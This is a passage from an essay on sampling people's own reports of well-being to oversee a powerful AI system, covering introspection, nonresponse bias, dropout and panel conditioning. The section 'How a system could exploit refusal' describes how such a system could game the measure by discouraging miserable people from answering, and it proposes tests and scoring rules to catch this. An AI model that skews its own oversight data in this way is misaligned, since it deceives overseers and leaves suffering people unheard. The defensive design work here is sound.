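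The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is much more doubtful. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he argues that even careful people in good conditions often get the broad outline of their own experience wrong. He complains that even critics of introspection, the observation of one's own mind, accuse it only of minor faults, such as momentary slips and mistakes about fine detail. Many people believe that they see a wide area clearly, until they try to identify a playing card held off to one side. In an example closer to well-being, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to wash the dishes. He looks inward, finds no anger and sincerely denies it, but he concedes that she reads his face better than he reads his own mind.

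Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested their disagreement on a volunteer. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), they interview a young woman, given the pseudonym Melanie, about what she was experiencing when her beeper went off. Mind Hacks' *Fighting over inner experience* (2008) describes her as interested in psychology but new to these debates. The publisher put the transcripts and recordings online, so readers can judge whether the interviewers led her.

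Schwitzgebel objects that nobody can compare such reports with the experience itself. Melanie may forget details in the hours before her interview and fill the gaps with her ideas of what minds are like or with what the interviewers seem to expect. Hurlburt agrees that people's generalisations about themselves are often wrong, but he replies that reports about one concrete moment are more reliable, particularly once a person has had some practice. He points out that the reports often surprise the people who give them. Someone who is sure that she talks to herself all day may report no inner speech, which would be odd if her reports came only from her preconceptions. A sceptic can answer that a report may contradict one preconception and still follow another.

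Neither side has an independent measurement to settle the matter, but the safeguard needs much less than Hurlburt's method tries to deliver. It does not depend on whether Melanie thinks in words or pictures. Kahneman and Riis require only that people can tell good moments from bad ones and stronger feelings from weaker ones, and that one person's reports are comparable with another's. They also suggest the simpler question of whether the respondent is impatient for the current situation to end or would prefer it to continue. People can answer that without naming an emotion, though their answer also reflects what they expect to happen next. Schwitzgebel's example of the dishes suggests that people can fail to notice even whether a moment is good or bad.

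Long interviews with a random subset of the panel could provide a partial check. Suppose interviewers go back over one recent report with each of 50 panel members and conclude that the quick ratings were 0.3 points too high on average. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 1 point between people, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14, which is accurate enough to be useful. The interviewers should be humans who do not depend on the system that uses the reports, because an interviewer can suggest an answer far more strongly than a sliding scale can.

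### Errors that a lottery cannot remove

In a random sample, mistakes that differ from person to person mostly cancel out, as when some people move the slider a little too far and others not far enough. The rest shows up as ordinary sampling error. But mistakes that everyone shares stay in the average. Suppose everyone, out of politeness, rates their feelings half a point too high. With variances of 1 and 2 again, the average of 1,000 single reports has a standard error of 0.055, and the average of a million has one of 0.0017, but both averages are half a point too high.

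A constant error cancels out in comparisons. If people exaggerate by half a point in both June and December, the measured change between the two months is still correct. The comparison fails if the exaggeration changes, for example because an AI companion has taught its users to describe dread as excitement.

Differences in how cultures report happiness can also be mistaken for differences in happiness itself. Kahneman and Riis note that the French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans, and suggest that French norms about how to judge a life and what to say about it could explain the entire gap. Asking people how they feel in the moment may avoid some of these norms. Kahneman and Riis cite a study in which Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students when looking back, but the same level when they answered in the moment. However, norms can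 also affect momentary answers, and one study of students is weak evidence that such answers can be compared across all of humanity.

Even when the answers are accurate, the analysis leaves room for error and choice. Peeters and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 12 research teams received the same experience-sampling data and decided which symptoms a therapist should treat. No two teams selected the same symptoms. Only 7.4% of the studies in the review had plans registered before data collection. Organisers of a testimony panel should publish the full analysis plan before the first signal, because a system that could choose among reasonable analyses could choose the conclusion it preferred. They should also fix the questions in advance. Researchers increasingly let software adapt the length, content or timing of questionnaires to each participant, which reduces the burden on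 participants but would let whoever controls the software make several decisions meant for the lottery.

### Judgments about a whole life

Even accurate momentary reports leave out what people think of their lives. To turn moments into a total, Kahneman and Riis assume that every moment has equal weight and that the order of the feelings makes no difference. They accept that the order of events can change the feelings, since a hard game of tennis feels different before a rich lunch than after it. But under their assumptions, a life that starts in misery and ends in joy gets the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse order, though many people would strongly prefer the first.

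People also learn some facts only after the moment has passed. A man who spends a delightful year with a business partner who is robbing him will report being happy at every signal, and only his later judgment of that year will take the theft into account.

Kahneman once regarded people's evaluations of their lives as flawed indicators of how happy their moments had been, but he had given up that view by the time he wrote with Riis. They argue that evaluations matter in their own right, because people care deeply about the story of their lives and because memories guide their decisions. In a holiday study they cite, remembered enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip, but enjoyment reported during the trip did not. Among the colonoscopy patients, 45% of those who ranked the procedure as the worst experience on the list later came back for another, compared with 64% of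 those who ranked it as the mildest.

Kahneman and Riis conclude that researchers should measure both how people feel in the moment and how they judge their experience afterward, and keep the results separate. The same randomly drawn people can give both kinds of report, but preferably on different occasions, because questions about income or health can distort what people say next about their feelings. Having both does not settle which one a system should act on. Redelmeier and colleagues prolonged an unpleasant procedure so that patients would remember it more kindly and be more willing to return for an examination that can detect cancer. Return rates were 53% with the longer ending and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference had been larger, a system that counted only moments would have had no reason to accept the extra minutes of discomfort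 unless it also counted the later moments of the lives they saved.

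## Survey benchmarks on who does not answer

Lotteries can determine whom to ask and when, but each person still decides whether to answer. The error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't is nonresponse bias. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, define it with a formula from the survey statistician Jelke Bethlehem:

bias = Cov(*p*, *Y*) / *p̄*.

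*Y* is a person's answer, *p* is their response propensity (the chance that they will answer if asked), and *p̄* is the average propensity.

Suppose half the population is content and answers 30% of the time, and the other half is miserable and answers 10% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 people will yield answers from about 150 contented people and 50 miserable ones, so 75% of respondents will be content, compared with 50% of the population. The formula gives the same result when *Y* is 1 for contented people and 0 for miserable ones. The average of *p* × *Y* is 0.15, and the product of the two averages is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing the difference, 0.05, by the average propensity of 0.2 gives a bias of 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The formula predicts this error from people's propensities to answer, whereas Meng's identity measures the same kind of error from who actually answered.

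Nonresponse can distort a trend even when each group's response rate stays constant. If contented people are always three times as likely to answer a survey as others, and their true share falls from 90% to 50%, the survey will show a fall from 96% to 75%, about half the real decline.

### Three surveys and an official count

There is no official count of contented people, so the best evidence on nonresponse comes from questions whose true answer is known. Bradley and colleagues checked three online surveys, which asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination in early 2021, against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of people who had received a first dose.

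| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Who could be drawn | Active Facebook users | Households with a mobile number or email address on file | Members of a panel recruited by post |
| Error in May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

All three surveys used random selection, and the largest, Delphi–Facebook, was the least accurate. In April, a week of its answers was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The small panel's 95% range included the official CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Census survey's range missed it in almost every wave. The CDC figure also has errors, but even if it was off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook was still wrong by at least 14 points and the Census survey by at least 11.

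The errors were only a few points in January and then grew. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen without any change in people's willingness to respond. When hardly anyone is vaccinated, it makes little difference if vaccinated people answer more readily.

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap. The Census Bureau could invite only about 81% of the households on its list, because it had no mobile number or email address for the rest. Ipsos drew from a list of postal addresses and gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had no internet at home. Only 21 of the 995 respondents in one March wave came from this offline group, but leaving them out would have made the estimated vaccination rate half a percentage point higher and less accurate.

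A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos worded its vaccination question differently, which may have affected its results.

### What weighting can correct

Weighting respondents to match the population on characteristics such as age works when willingness to answer depends only on those characteristics. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and 60% of the young and 40% of the old are content. If 30% of young people and 10% of old people answer, whatever their mood, then 55% of respondents will be content. Giving the two age groups equal weight brings the estimate to the true figure of 50%.

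Suppose half the population is content, and that contented people of any age answer 30% of the time and miserable people 10%. Then 75% of respondents will be content, and weighting by age lowers the estimate only to 74%. Quotas fail for the same reason. Adding characteristics besides age doesn't help if contented people are three times as likely to answer within every group.

Something similar seems to have happened in the vaccination surveys. Before weighting, 55% of Household Pulse respondents in a March wave had a four-year degree, compared with 30% of American adults. The Census Bureau corrected this imbalance and also weighted by race, but the survey was still 14 points off in May. To test Delphi–Facebook's weaker weighting scheme, Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender. Axios–Ipsos then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared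 with 11 for Delphi–Facebook, so most of the difference must come from something other than the choice of weighting variables.

Pew Research Center weights its polls by major demographic characteristics, but finds that its telephone polls still greatly overstate civic engagement, probably because people who are active in their communities are also more likely to answer surveys. Pew notes that civic engagement has little to do with political attitudes. It may have much more to do with loneliness, so a method that is good enough for political polling could still be poor for collecting people's reports of their own experience.

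Organisers could weight by something more closely related to misery than age, such as hospital admissions or antidepressant prescriptions, if the sampling frame records them. That would help with the kinds of misery that leave a record.

In principle, weighting by willingness to answer itself would remove the whole error. Dividing the 150 contented respondents by 30% and the 50 miserable ones by 10% gives the correct 500 of each. But to know that only 10% of miserable people answer, organisers must already know how many miserable people stayed silent. If the consuming system estimated the miserable group's willingness at 20%, the weighted result would be 67% content instead of 50%.

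A better source is a follow-up of people who didn't answer. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, 8,000 don't reply, and human interviewers visit 200 of those 8,000, drawn by lot. If all 200 talk to them, about 44% will turn out to be content, and the estimate for all 10,000 will be 50%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But if only 75% of the contented people and 25% of the miserable ones agree to talk, the estimate will be 71%. Organisers should therefore spend their money on persuading nearly all of a small group to answer rather than a few more people from a large one.

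### Response rates as a warning sign

The formula shows that a survey with a high response rate can still be biased. If contented people answered 90% of the time and miserable people 30%, the response rate would be 60% instead of 20%, but 75% of respondents would still be content. Efforts to raise the rate can even make the bias worse. If reminders persuade only contented people, raising their response rate from 30% to 50%, the overall rate rises to 30% and 83% of respondents are content.

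*The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies designed to measure this bias. According to a summary by the US National Academies, it found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. Later evidence is mixed, and Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers that found less bias where response rates were higher.

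Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell over the period, for instance from 61% to 51% in the European Social Survey, but nonresponse bias did not increase. They measured bias with a check that needs no outside data. Among married people who live only with their spouse, about half must be women, so a survey in which 60% of this group are women overrepresents wives. In each of four projects, between 20% and 25% of the surveys failed this test, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

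This is good evidence that falling response rates did not upset the balance between husbands and wives, but much weaker evidence about contentment. The check also leaves out everyone who lives alone, a group that probably includes many of the loneliest people.

The response rate limits how large the error can be. If 20% of people answer and 75% of those are content, the true share of content people could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the others are, to 95%, if all of them are. With a 90% response rate, the range would be 68% to 78%. Organisers can publish this range without assuming anything about the people who did not answer.

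### Acceptance and compliance

Experience sampling usually has far higher published rates than surveys or citizens' assemblies, but the percentages refer to different things.

| Type of study | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assemblies | Usually 2–5% | Invited people who volunteer |
| Census Household Pulse, 2021 | Roughly 7–8% | Invitations that lead to an answer |
| Four European survey projects | 47–60% (medians) | Sampled people who complete the survey |
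| Experience sampling | About 79% on average | Signals answered by people who have agreed to take part |

*Ecological momentary assessment* (another name for experience sampling), by Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), is a meta-analysis of how a study's design and participants predict dropout and compliance, the share of signals people answer. *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a blog post from m-Path, a team that makes an experience-sampling app, gives an average compliance of about 79% across meta-analyses. *Understanding health behaviours in context* gives 81.4%, pooled from 348 estimates in studies of adults outside clinical settings.

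These figures exclude people who refused to join. Konstantin Drexl, who studies young people at Lausanne University Hospital, and his colleagues therefore examine acceptance, compliance and retention separately. If 3% of invited people accept and then answer 79% of their signals, organisers receive reports for only 2.4% of the moments they selected. A testimony panel should recruit a larger share of the people it invites than an assembly does, since answering a few questions on a phone is much easier than giving up several weekends. The size of the difference is hard to predict, especially for a worldwide sample.

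m-Path cites a meta-analysis in which studies that paid participants had 7% higher compliance on average. It also reports that paying at all seems to matter more than the amount. Very large payments can attract people who sign up for the money and soon stop answering.

More answers do not necessarily mean less bias, however. If payment doubled everyone's willingness to answer, the estimate in the opening example would still be 75% content. If it added ten percentage points to both groups' response rates, contented people would answer 40% of the time and miserable people 20%, and the estimate would fall to 67%. Payment works best when it appeals most to people who would otherwise refuse. It may well attract people who are miserable because they are poor, but it will have less effect on someone too depressed to pick up the phone.

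### Signals that people miss in a bad mood

Even people who want to take part miss some prompts, and their mood may influence which ones. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone who ignores a prompt during a marital dispute. *Introducing FRED*, which describes software for giving participants feedback, suggests that people may also skip questions when they are severely distressed or in a bar with friends. Missing answers can therefore make people seem either happier or less happy than they are.

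Good average compliance can hide a bias of this kind. Suppose a woman is in a good mood half the time. She answers 90% of signals when in a good mood and 68% when in a bad one, so her overall compliance is 79%, which is typical. She will be in a good mood in 57% of her reports.

When someone misses a signal, researchers cannot observe that person's mood at the time, so some use the person's previous report as a stand-in. *Uncovering the Missing Pieces* describes conflicting results. In a study of 450 students, enthusiasm was the only feeling that predicted whether they would answer the next signal, and the researchers concluded that experiences during the day were of secondary importance. In data from more than 1,000 adults, people who had felt disturbed or been away from home at the previous signal were more likely to miss the next one. Neither study could detect the effect of an argument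 that started after the previous signal.

Asking people afterwards about the signals they missed can recover some of the missing information. *In the moment, out of reach* describes a study in which adolescents reported each day why they had missed signals the day before. They were mostly asleep for the early signal, constrained by school for the late-morning one, and often at work for the evening one. Organisers could also ask how the person had felt at the time, though the answer would rely on memory.

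People may miss more prompts when the timing is random. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries answered 63.4% of their prompts on average over nine days. The odds of an answer were 21% lower for randomly timed prompts than for those triggered by sitting or walking, and 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays. Organisers know when each missed prompt was sent, so they can give weekend reports extra weight, but they still have to assume that people who answered at the weekend felt much like those who didn't.

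A fixed schedule might bring in more answers, but random signals still look preferable when the system has a stake in the result, as long as organisers publish how many answers are missing.

### People who cannot answer

Some people have a response propensity of zero. Infants cannot say how they feel, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia. Others could answer but are not asked. The Household Pulse Survey, for example, covers only adults in ordinary households, so it leaves out prisoners and nursing home residents.

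Groups who cannot answer may barely affect the average. If 5% of the population cannot answer and 70% of the rest are content, then between 66.5% and 71.5% of the whole population is content. But a system that relies only on testimony would have no evidence about how that 5% are doing, and they are among the people least able to complain in any other way.

Simpler questions can reduce the number of people left out. Someone who cannot rate a feeling from 0 to 100 may still be able to indicate whether they want the current situation to stop, a question Kahneman and Riis suggested. *Completion Rates of Smart Technology Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* systematically reviews experience-sampling studies in groups with a higher likelihood of cognitive impairment.

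For infants and others who cannot report their experience in any form, organisers need observers. They can still choose the person and the moment at random, then ask a carer and a visiting observer to describe the person's behaviour. These descriptions are not the person's own testimony. A carer may misread the signs, and a neglectful one has a reason to lie. Organisers should publish these results separately from self-reports, and the system that uses them should not choose or train the observers.

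### Dropouts and replacements

Assos and colleagues studied dropout in 25 citizens' assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. The researchers suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope with problems such as illness, a cancelled childcare arrangement or a last-minute shift at work.

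The algorithm uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. It then simulates many possible sets of dropouts and chooses the group of alternates that would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, it kept panels more representative than existing practice did, with fewer alternates.

Gambhir and colleagues object that the estimated chances of dropping out may be wrong and that members may not drop out independently, since bad weather or a communication failure can affect many people at once. Their method prepares for the worst pattern of dropouts within set limits. They found that setting these limits too loosely tends to give worse results than setting them too tightly. The method also keeps every volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum, whereas the earlier algorithm often made some people certain to be picked.

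Both methods protect the quotas, but the quotas do not cover mood. Suppose a standing panel (one questioned repeatedly) starts out half content and half miserable. In each round, 10% of the content members and 30% of the miserable ones leave. Organisers replace them with people of the same age, sex and income, half of whom are content. The panel will be 55% content after one round and 72% after ten, and will settle at 75%, while meeting every demographic quota throughout.

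Drawing a fresh panel for each round would prevent this drift, though the people invited could still select themselves by choosing whether to join. Organisers who keep a standing panel should compare the earlier reports of those who left and those who stayed. They should also try to find out why people left, because someone who died or went into hospital is very different from someone who lost interest.

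Informal replacement is worse. Jabkowski and colleagues excluded surveys that let interviewers replace people who had refused or could not be reached. They also warn that when people fill in a survey themselves, the person drawn may ask someone else in the household to do it. If a frightened wife is drawn and her husband answers, the organisers will record a response but lose the testimony they most needed.

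### Compulsory service

Courts in many countries summon jurors by lot and can penalise those who don't turn up. If testimony worked the same way and everyone complied, people would all be equally likely to respond and the nonresponse bias would disappear.

A humane system would have to excuse people who are ill, grieving or caring for someone. If a sample had equal numbers of miserable and contented people, and half of the miserable people but none of the contented ones were excused, 67% of the remaining witnesses would be content. Refusing all excuses would remove this bias, but it would force people to talk about their lives at a very hard time.

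Compulsion also affects what people say. An official can check whether someone attended but not whether they told the truth about how they felt. If everyone answers but a fifth of the miserable people claim to be content because they resent the summons or fear what the authorities will do with their answer, the result will be 60%. The torture treaty protects witnesses from punishment whatever they say, but a law that punishes silence would make that promise harder to believe.

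A milder duty would avoid much of this conflict. The law could require employers, schools and care homes to let people answer, and organisers to reach everyone drawn, while leaving each person free to refuse in private. That would remove obstacles that other people create, but organisers would still need the follow-up visits for people who don't want to talk.

### How a system could exploit refusal

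A system that cannot choose who is sampled may still be able to discourage some of those people from answering. Suppose half the population is contented, half is miserable, and 20% of each group would respond to a survey. If the system halves the response rate among miserable people, the reported share of contented people rises from 50% to 67%, even though the sample was random and everyone who responded was honest.

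A superintelligence could keep some misery out of the survey without knowing who is miserable. A 40-minute questionnaire puts off exhausted people more than rested ones, and a demand for proof of address puts off people without a stable home. A rumour that answers affect benefit payments would frighten the people who depend on them. A system that manages work rotas could schedule shifts that clash with interviews, and one that influences school rules on phones could stop pupils from answering during school hours. Each of these might also have an innocent explanation.

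Gambhir and colleagues model an adversary that is weaker than a real system could be. Their adversary can change, within limits, which pool members are likely to drop out, but it can't change the expected total number of dropouts, whereas a real system could cause any number.

Organisers can test for some of this interference. They could send half the invitations, chosen at random, through the system's usual channels and half through human visitors. If 75% of 500 respondents in one group and 65% of 500 in the other are content, the 10-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points and would justify an investigation. They could also check whether recently bereaved or evicted people, identified from independent records, answer less often than others. This second test might catch a system that discourages people from answering through both routes, which the first would miss.

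Another defence is for organisers to score the system on the share of all invited people who report being content, rather than the share of respondents who do. In the opening example, that is 15%. Silencing miserable people would then not raise the system's score, because a refusal would count the same as a report of misery. The system would still gain from pestering contented people to answer, or from pressuring miserable people to claim they were content. Organisers would therefore have to send all the reminders themselves and keep individual refusals secret from the system. The 15% would also be useless as an estimate of how many people are content, so organisers would need to calculate that separately.

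## Experiments on being asked repeatedly

Even a panel member who answers every signal can become less typical, because the questions may change her. Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for any change that earlier questioning causes in people's answers or behaviour. Experience-sampling researchers usually call it reactivity.

Suppose a woman on a standing panel rates her marriage every week. After a few months, thinking about it so often may have changed how she feels about it. She may also have learned that a low rating brings up five more questions, or begun to care what the organisers think of her. Any of these could shift her ratings while marriages outside the panel stay the same.

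### How questions change answers

*Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020) uses a standard model in which a person understands a question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and then picks a response. Earlier interviews can affect each step.

One way that interviewing people can change their later answers is by making them reflect. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) describes a theory that people who have been interviewed discuss the topics with friends, follow the news more closely or think things over. According to this theory, opinions that they first made up on the spot then become settled.

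Thinking about a survey's questions can also lead people to act. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which unemployed members of an employment survey increasingly joined government job programmes, as administrative records confirmed. Regular questions about loneliness might likewise prompt lonely people to phone a friend. Their later reports would be true, but would describe people who had received a reminder that almost nobody else gets.

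Members also learn which answers shorten the interview. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, gives the example of someone who remembers a long series of questions about his job and, to avoid them at the next interview, says he is out of work. Organisers can remove this temptation by asking the same number of questions whatever the answer.

Concern about appearances can change answers in either direction. People who come to trust the organisers may admit more, while others feel ashamed of what they admitted and take it back. Cornesse and colleagues cite one study in which repeated questions about drunk driving and minor theft made people more likely to report such behaviour. In another, earlier questions about alcohol and drugs made people less likely to report using them.

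People can come to interpret the same question differently over time. Stone (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describes research in which people who kept answering items about anxiety gradually set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious, which would lower reported anxiety even if nobody felt calmer. An extreme event such as childbirth can also change what a person means by ten out of ten for pain.

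### Separating conditioning from real change and dropout

A change in someone's answers between March and September could come from being asked repeatedly or from events in her life. Comparing experienced members with new ones on the same day solves this problem, because both groups are living through the same period. But it introduces another, because some people have dropped out of the experienced group, and those who remain may differ from the new members.

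Suppose half of all recruits are content, and 90% of the content recruits and 70% of the others return for a second interview. The returning group will be 56% content even if the first interview changed nobody. A fresh group will be 50% content, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the six-point difference to the first interview.

Random assignment to more or fewer interviews avoids this as long as both groups keep the same kinds of people. Without it, analysts can use a survey with at least three rounds and overlapping groups, and compare people at their second interview with first-time interviewees who later return for a second. In the example, both groups would then be 56% content, and any remaining gap would be evidence of conditioning.

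*Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) used three rounds of that American survey to compare people who had joined in 2006 with people who joined in 2008. It found convincing evidence that earlier interviews had affected answers to at least some questions. Halpern-Manners had concluded in his dissertation that this effect, called panel conditioning, could influence answers to a wide range of questions about attitudes and behaviour, including many that sociologists commonly use.

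No design can reveal what people would have said if nobody had asked them. The closest substitute is the first answer of someone new.

### Evidence from surveys

*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes an experiment on Pew Research Center's standing panel. Pew questioned the panel about news and media in November 2019. It then asked 1,000 randomly chosen members no more questions on the subject until August 2020, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. That August, it questioned both groups, along with a new set of recruits.

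The researchers expected harmful conditioning to make people follow the news more or take more interest in politics, but they found no sign of this. People with more survey experience reported less interest. Among members Pew had spared from repeated questioning, 57% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those it had kept asking. New recruits were more likely than spared members to say they discussed politics nearly every day (24% versus 18%).

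Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures are probably more honest, because people who trust a pollster no longer need to look well informed, but they acknowledge that fatigue could also explain the drop. Without an independent record of how much news people followed, nobody can be sure. If reported misery fell by seven points on a testimony panel, organisers would likewise struggle to tell whether members had become more honest, more tired or happier.

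Pew also compared groups that had joined in different years. The newest group consistently reported lower voter registration, typically by 4 to 7 points, so joining the panel probably prompted some people to register. In official turnout records, the groups differed only in 2014, when 68% of the first group voted, compared with 62 to 64% of people who had not yet joined.

Burgard and colleagues combined 154 effects from 19 reports on sensitive questions, such as questions about drug use or sexual partners. On average, having been interviewed before made a very small and statistically insignificant difference to how socially acceptable people's answers were. More interviews did not strengthen the effect, but longer gaps between them weakened it.

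Some of the reports behind this average found medium or strong effects, but in opposite directions, so they cancel out. About half of the comparisons involved people with only one previous interview, so the analysis is weak evidence about a panel that answers every week for years.

The German experiment by Cornesse and colleagues tested much heavier questioning. For 16 weeks in 2020, they invited 5,598 members of a national panel to a weekly survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, while a randomly chosen control group of 799 continued with one general survey every two months. They then ran 112 tests for differences between the two groups' answers to the general surveys.

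The groups differed significantly in 21 tests. Chance alone would produce about six such results, so Cornesse and colleagues corrected strictly for the number of tests and adjusted for demographic differences. Five results remained significant, four of them about the pandemic. For example, people who had taken the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by the virus but were more concerned about it in general.

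The fifth result matters more for testimony. About six months after the weekly surveys ended, people who had taken part reported feeling less depressed than the control group, by 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Part of that gap may reflect who chose to take part. The main analysis left out people who had ignored every weekly invitation, but it could not leave out similar people from the control group, who had received no weekly invitations.

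Cornesse and colleagues conclude that conditioning is a minor issue, and their data support this for most questions. But the strict correction can hide real effects, and 21 differences is over three times what chance would produce. Even the newest members of the control group had received at least ten earlier invitations. The experiment therefore measured what weekly surveys add to an experienced panel, and it would have missed any change that happened in the first few interviews.

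Pennay and colleagues followed 1,333 members of the Life in Australia panel who answered the same questions every July from 2018 to 2021. If reflection makes opinions more settled, answers to two questions about the same attitude should become more consistent with each other each year. The researchers called this consistency "validity" and measured it for five attitudes.

| Attitude | Change in validity |
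|---|---|
| Social inclusion and justice | Rose |
| Acceptance of immigrants and minorities | Rose |
| Sense of belonging | No significant change |
| Political participation | No significant change |
| Sense of worth | Fell |

Sense of worth combined happiness over the past year with satisfaction with one's finances, so it is the closest of the five to what a testimony panel would ask about. The fall may be due to the pandemic rather than repeated questioning. The last two rounds took place during the pandemic, which could have made people unhappy without making them poorer.

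On 13 questions about subjects such as immigration and discrimination, members also moved slightly towards more socially acceptable answers. Pennay and colleagues suggest that people grow attached to a panel and want to be good members of it. That is plausible, but Australians in general may have changed their minds over those three years, and the study had no new recruits to compare with the members.

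### Evidence from repeated signals

Experience sampling repeats questions at much shorter intervals. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023), in *A mixed-method investigation into measurement reactivity to the experience sampling method*, randomly assigned 151 students to answer 30 or 60 items, three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Over the two weeks, the students answered faster, their ratings varied less, and they reported fewer positive feelings. Neither the number of questionnaires per day nor their length consistently affected these changes.

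The researchers also interviewed 50 of the students, who said they had become more aware of their emotions, but their ratings during the study indicated the opposite. Both could be right if students who paid closer attention to their feelings also became stricter about what counted as being aware of them, much as people did with the anxiety questions.

In an experiment published in 2024, 313 students in Germany received questions about their feelings either three or nine times a day for a week. Over that time they became slightly more certain of what they were feeling, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but their average mood showed no trend. Neither result depended on how often they were asked. Asking three times a day may be enough to produce the whole effect, or the increase in certainty may have had another cause. A group that answered only on the last day would have helped to distinguish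 these explanations.

Average mood can also stay the same while individuals change. In an earlier experiment, people low in depression became happier over the course of the study when signals were frequent, while people high in depression became happier when signals were infrequent. If that pattern is real, frequent signals would widen the measured gap in happiness between the two groups, and infrequent signals would narrow it.

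Stone's paper collects selected evidence that answer quality can change, but does not claim that it usually does. Among 706 American adults, response time fell by 32% over a week, mostly during the first nine signals. Practice could explain that, but in another study the share of answers given too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires.

Some studies have also found that people report more negative feelings at the start than they do later, for no apparent reason, though Stone notes that other evidence contradicts this. If the effect is real, the reports from every new standing panel would become less negative during the first few days, and a system that earned credit for improvement would get some without having improved anything.

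### How far the reassurance extends

Researchers disagree about how worried to be. Amaya and colleagues think Pew's current methods are enough to prevent large harmful effects. NORC's *Panel Conditioning* (2023), a brief from an organisation that runs survey panels, says operators can manage the risk by running a panel properly. Warren and Halpern-Manners argue in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (2012) that social scientists should worry more.

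Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, since conditioning can be small for most questions and still distort answers to a few. The experiments are also too small to rule out modest effects. With 1,000 people in Pew's smaller group, a difference between the two groups of existing members had to be about three points to be distinguishable from chance.

A testimony panel would be at greater risk from repeated questioning than most panels, because it would keep asking its members how their lives are going. Pew's panel changes topic from survey to survey, and Amaya and colleagues say researchers have found little cause for concern about panels of that kind. In the German experiment, four of the five lasting effects were on the topic that the weekly surveys had repeated.

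In another experiment, Halpern-Manners found that conditioning was strongest when surveys were close together and asked about past events that were hard to recall. Experience sampling asks about the present, which should reduce conditioning, but its signals are often only hours apart, which could increase it.

The largest difference from a survey panel like Pew's is that members of a testimony panel would know that a powerful system acts on what they say. Pew pays its members between $5 and $20 per survey, whatever they answer. If a man on a testimony panel reports pain on Monday and a doctor calls on Tuesday, he learns that complaints bring help. Another member might stop complaining because she fears that complaints bring unwanted changes to her life.

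Suppose half of a panel is content. If a fifth of the contented members learn to report misery to get help, only 40% of the panel will report being content. Fear would instead raise that figure, as it would under compulsory service. None of the experiments above measured this kind of learning, because the answers had no such consequences.

Organisers can weaken the link by giving the system only totals for large groups and never letting it respond to an individual report. But failing to respond when somebody reports agony would be hard to defend. It might be better to offer every member the same access to human help through a separate channel, regardless of their answers.

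### Why deliberation is different

Organisers of citizens' assemblies want the kind of change that pollsters try to avoid, because they hope members will leave with better-informed views.

That change makes members' reports less typical of the population. Suppose a woman rates her housing 3 out of 10 before an assembly on homelessness. She then spends four weekends listening to people who sleep in cars, and afterwards rates the same flat 6. She may be judging more wisely, and she may really feel better about the flat. But millions of people in similar flats have not heard those stories, and a system that took her 6 as representative would underestimate how unhappy they are with their housing.

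Discussion can also make members' answers more alike. Strangers answering an ordinary survey report separately, but assembly members who have spent several weekends together may share a vocabulary and a view of what counts as a hard life, so one persuasive speaker could shift many reports at once. Hours of discussion also influence people much more than a ten-minute questionnaire does, so the small effects in survey experiments are a poor guide to how much an assembly changes its members.

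Testimony and policy advice should therefore come from separate panels. If organisers can afford only one panel, they should collect its testimony before its first meeting. Former assembly members can stay in the sampling frame for later testimony panels, since they are part of the population and a fair lottery will select very few of them.

### Single use, rotation and fresh comparison groups

The simplest remedy is to ask each witness only once. Every answer is then a first answer, so if people exaggerate by a constant amount the first time they are asked, that exaggeration cancels out when organisers compare rounds.

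Rotation is a compromise between interviewing the same people every round and interviewing only new ones. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) describes the General Social Survey's new design, in which each round includes a new group of about 2,000 people, a group returning for a second interview and a group returning for a third and last one.

The table compares the methods if true contentment falls by two points a round and each earlier interview raises a person's reported contentment by two points. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that nobody drops out and that the rotation is already fully under way.

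| Round | True share content | Standing panel | Rotating panel | New people each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
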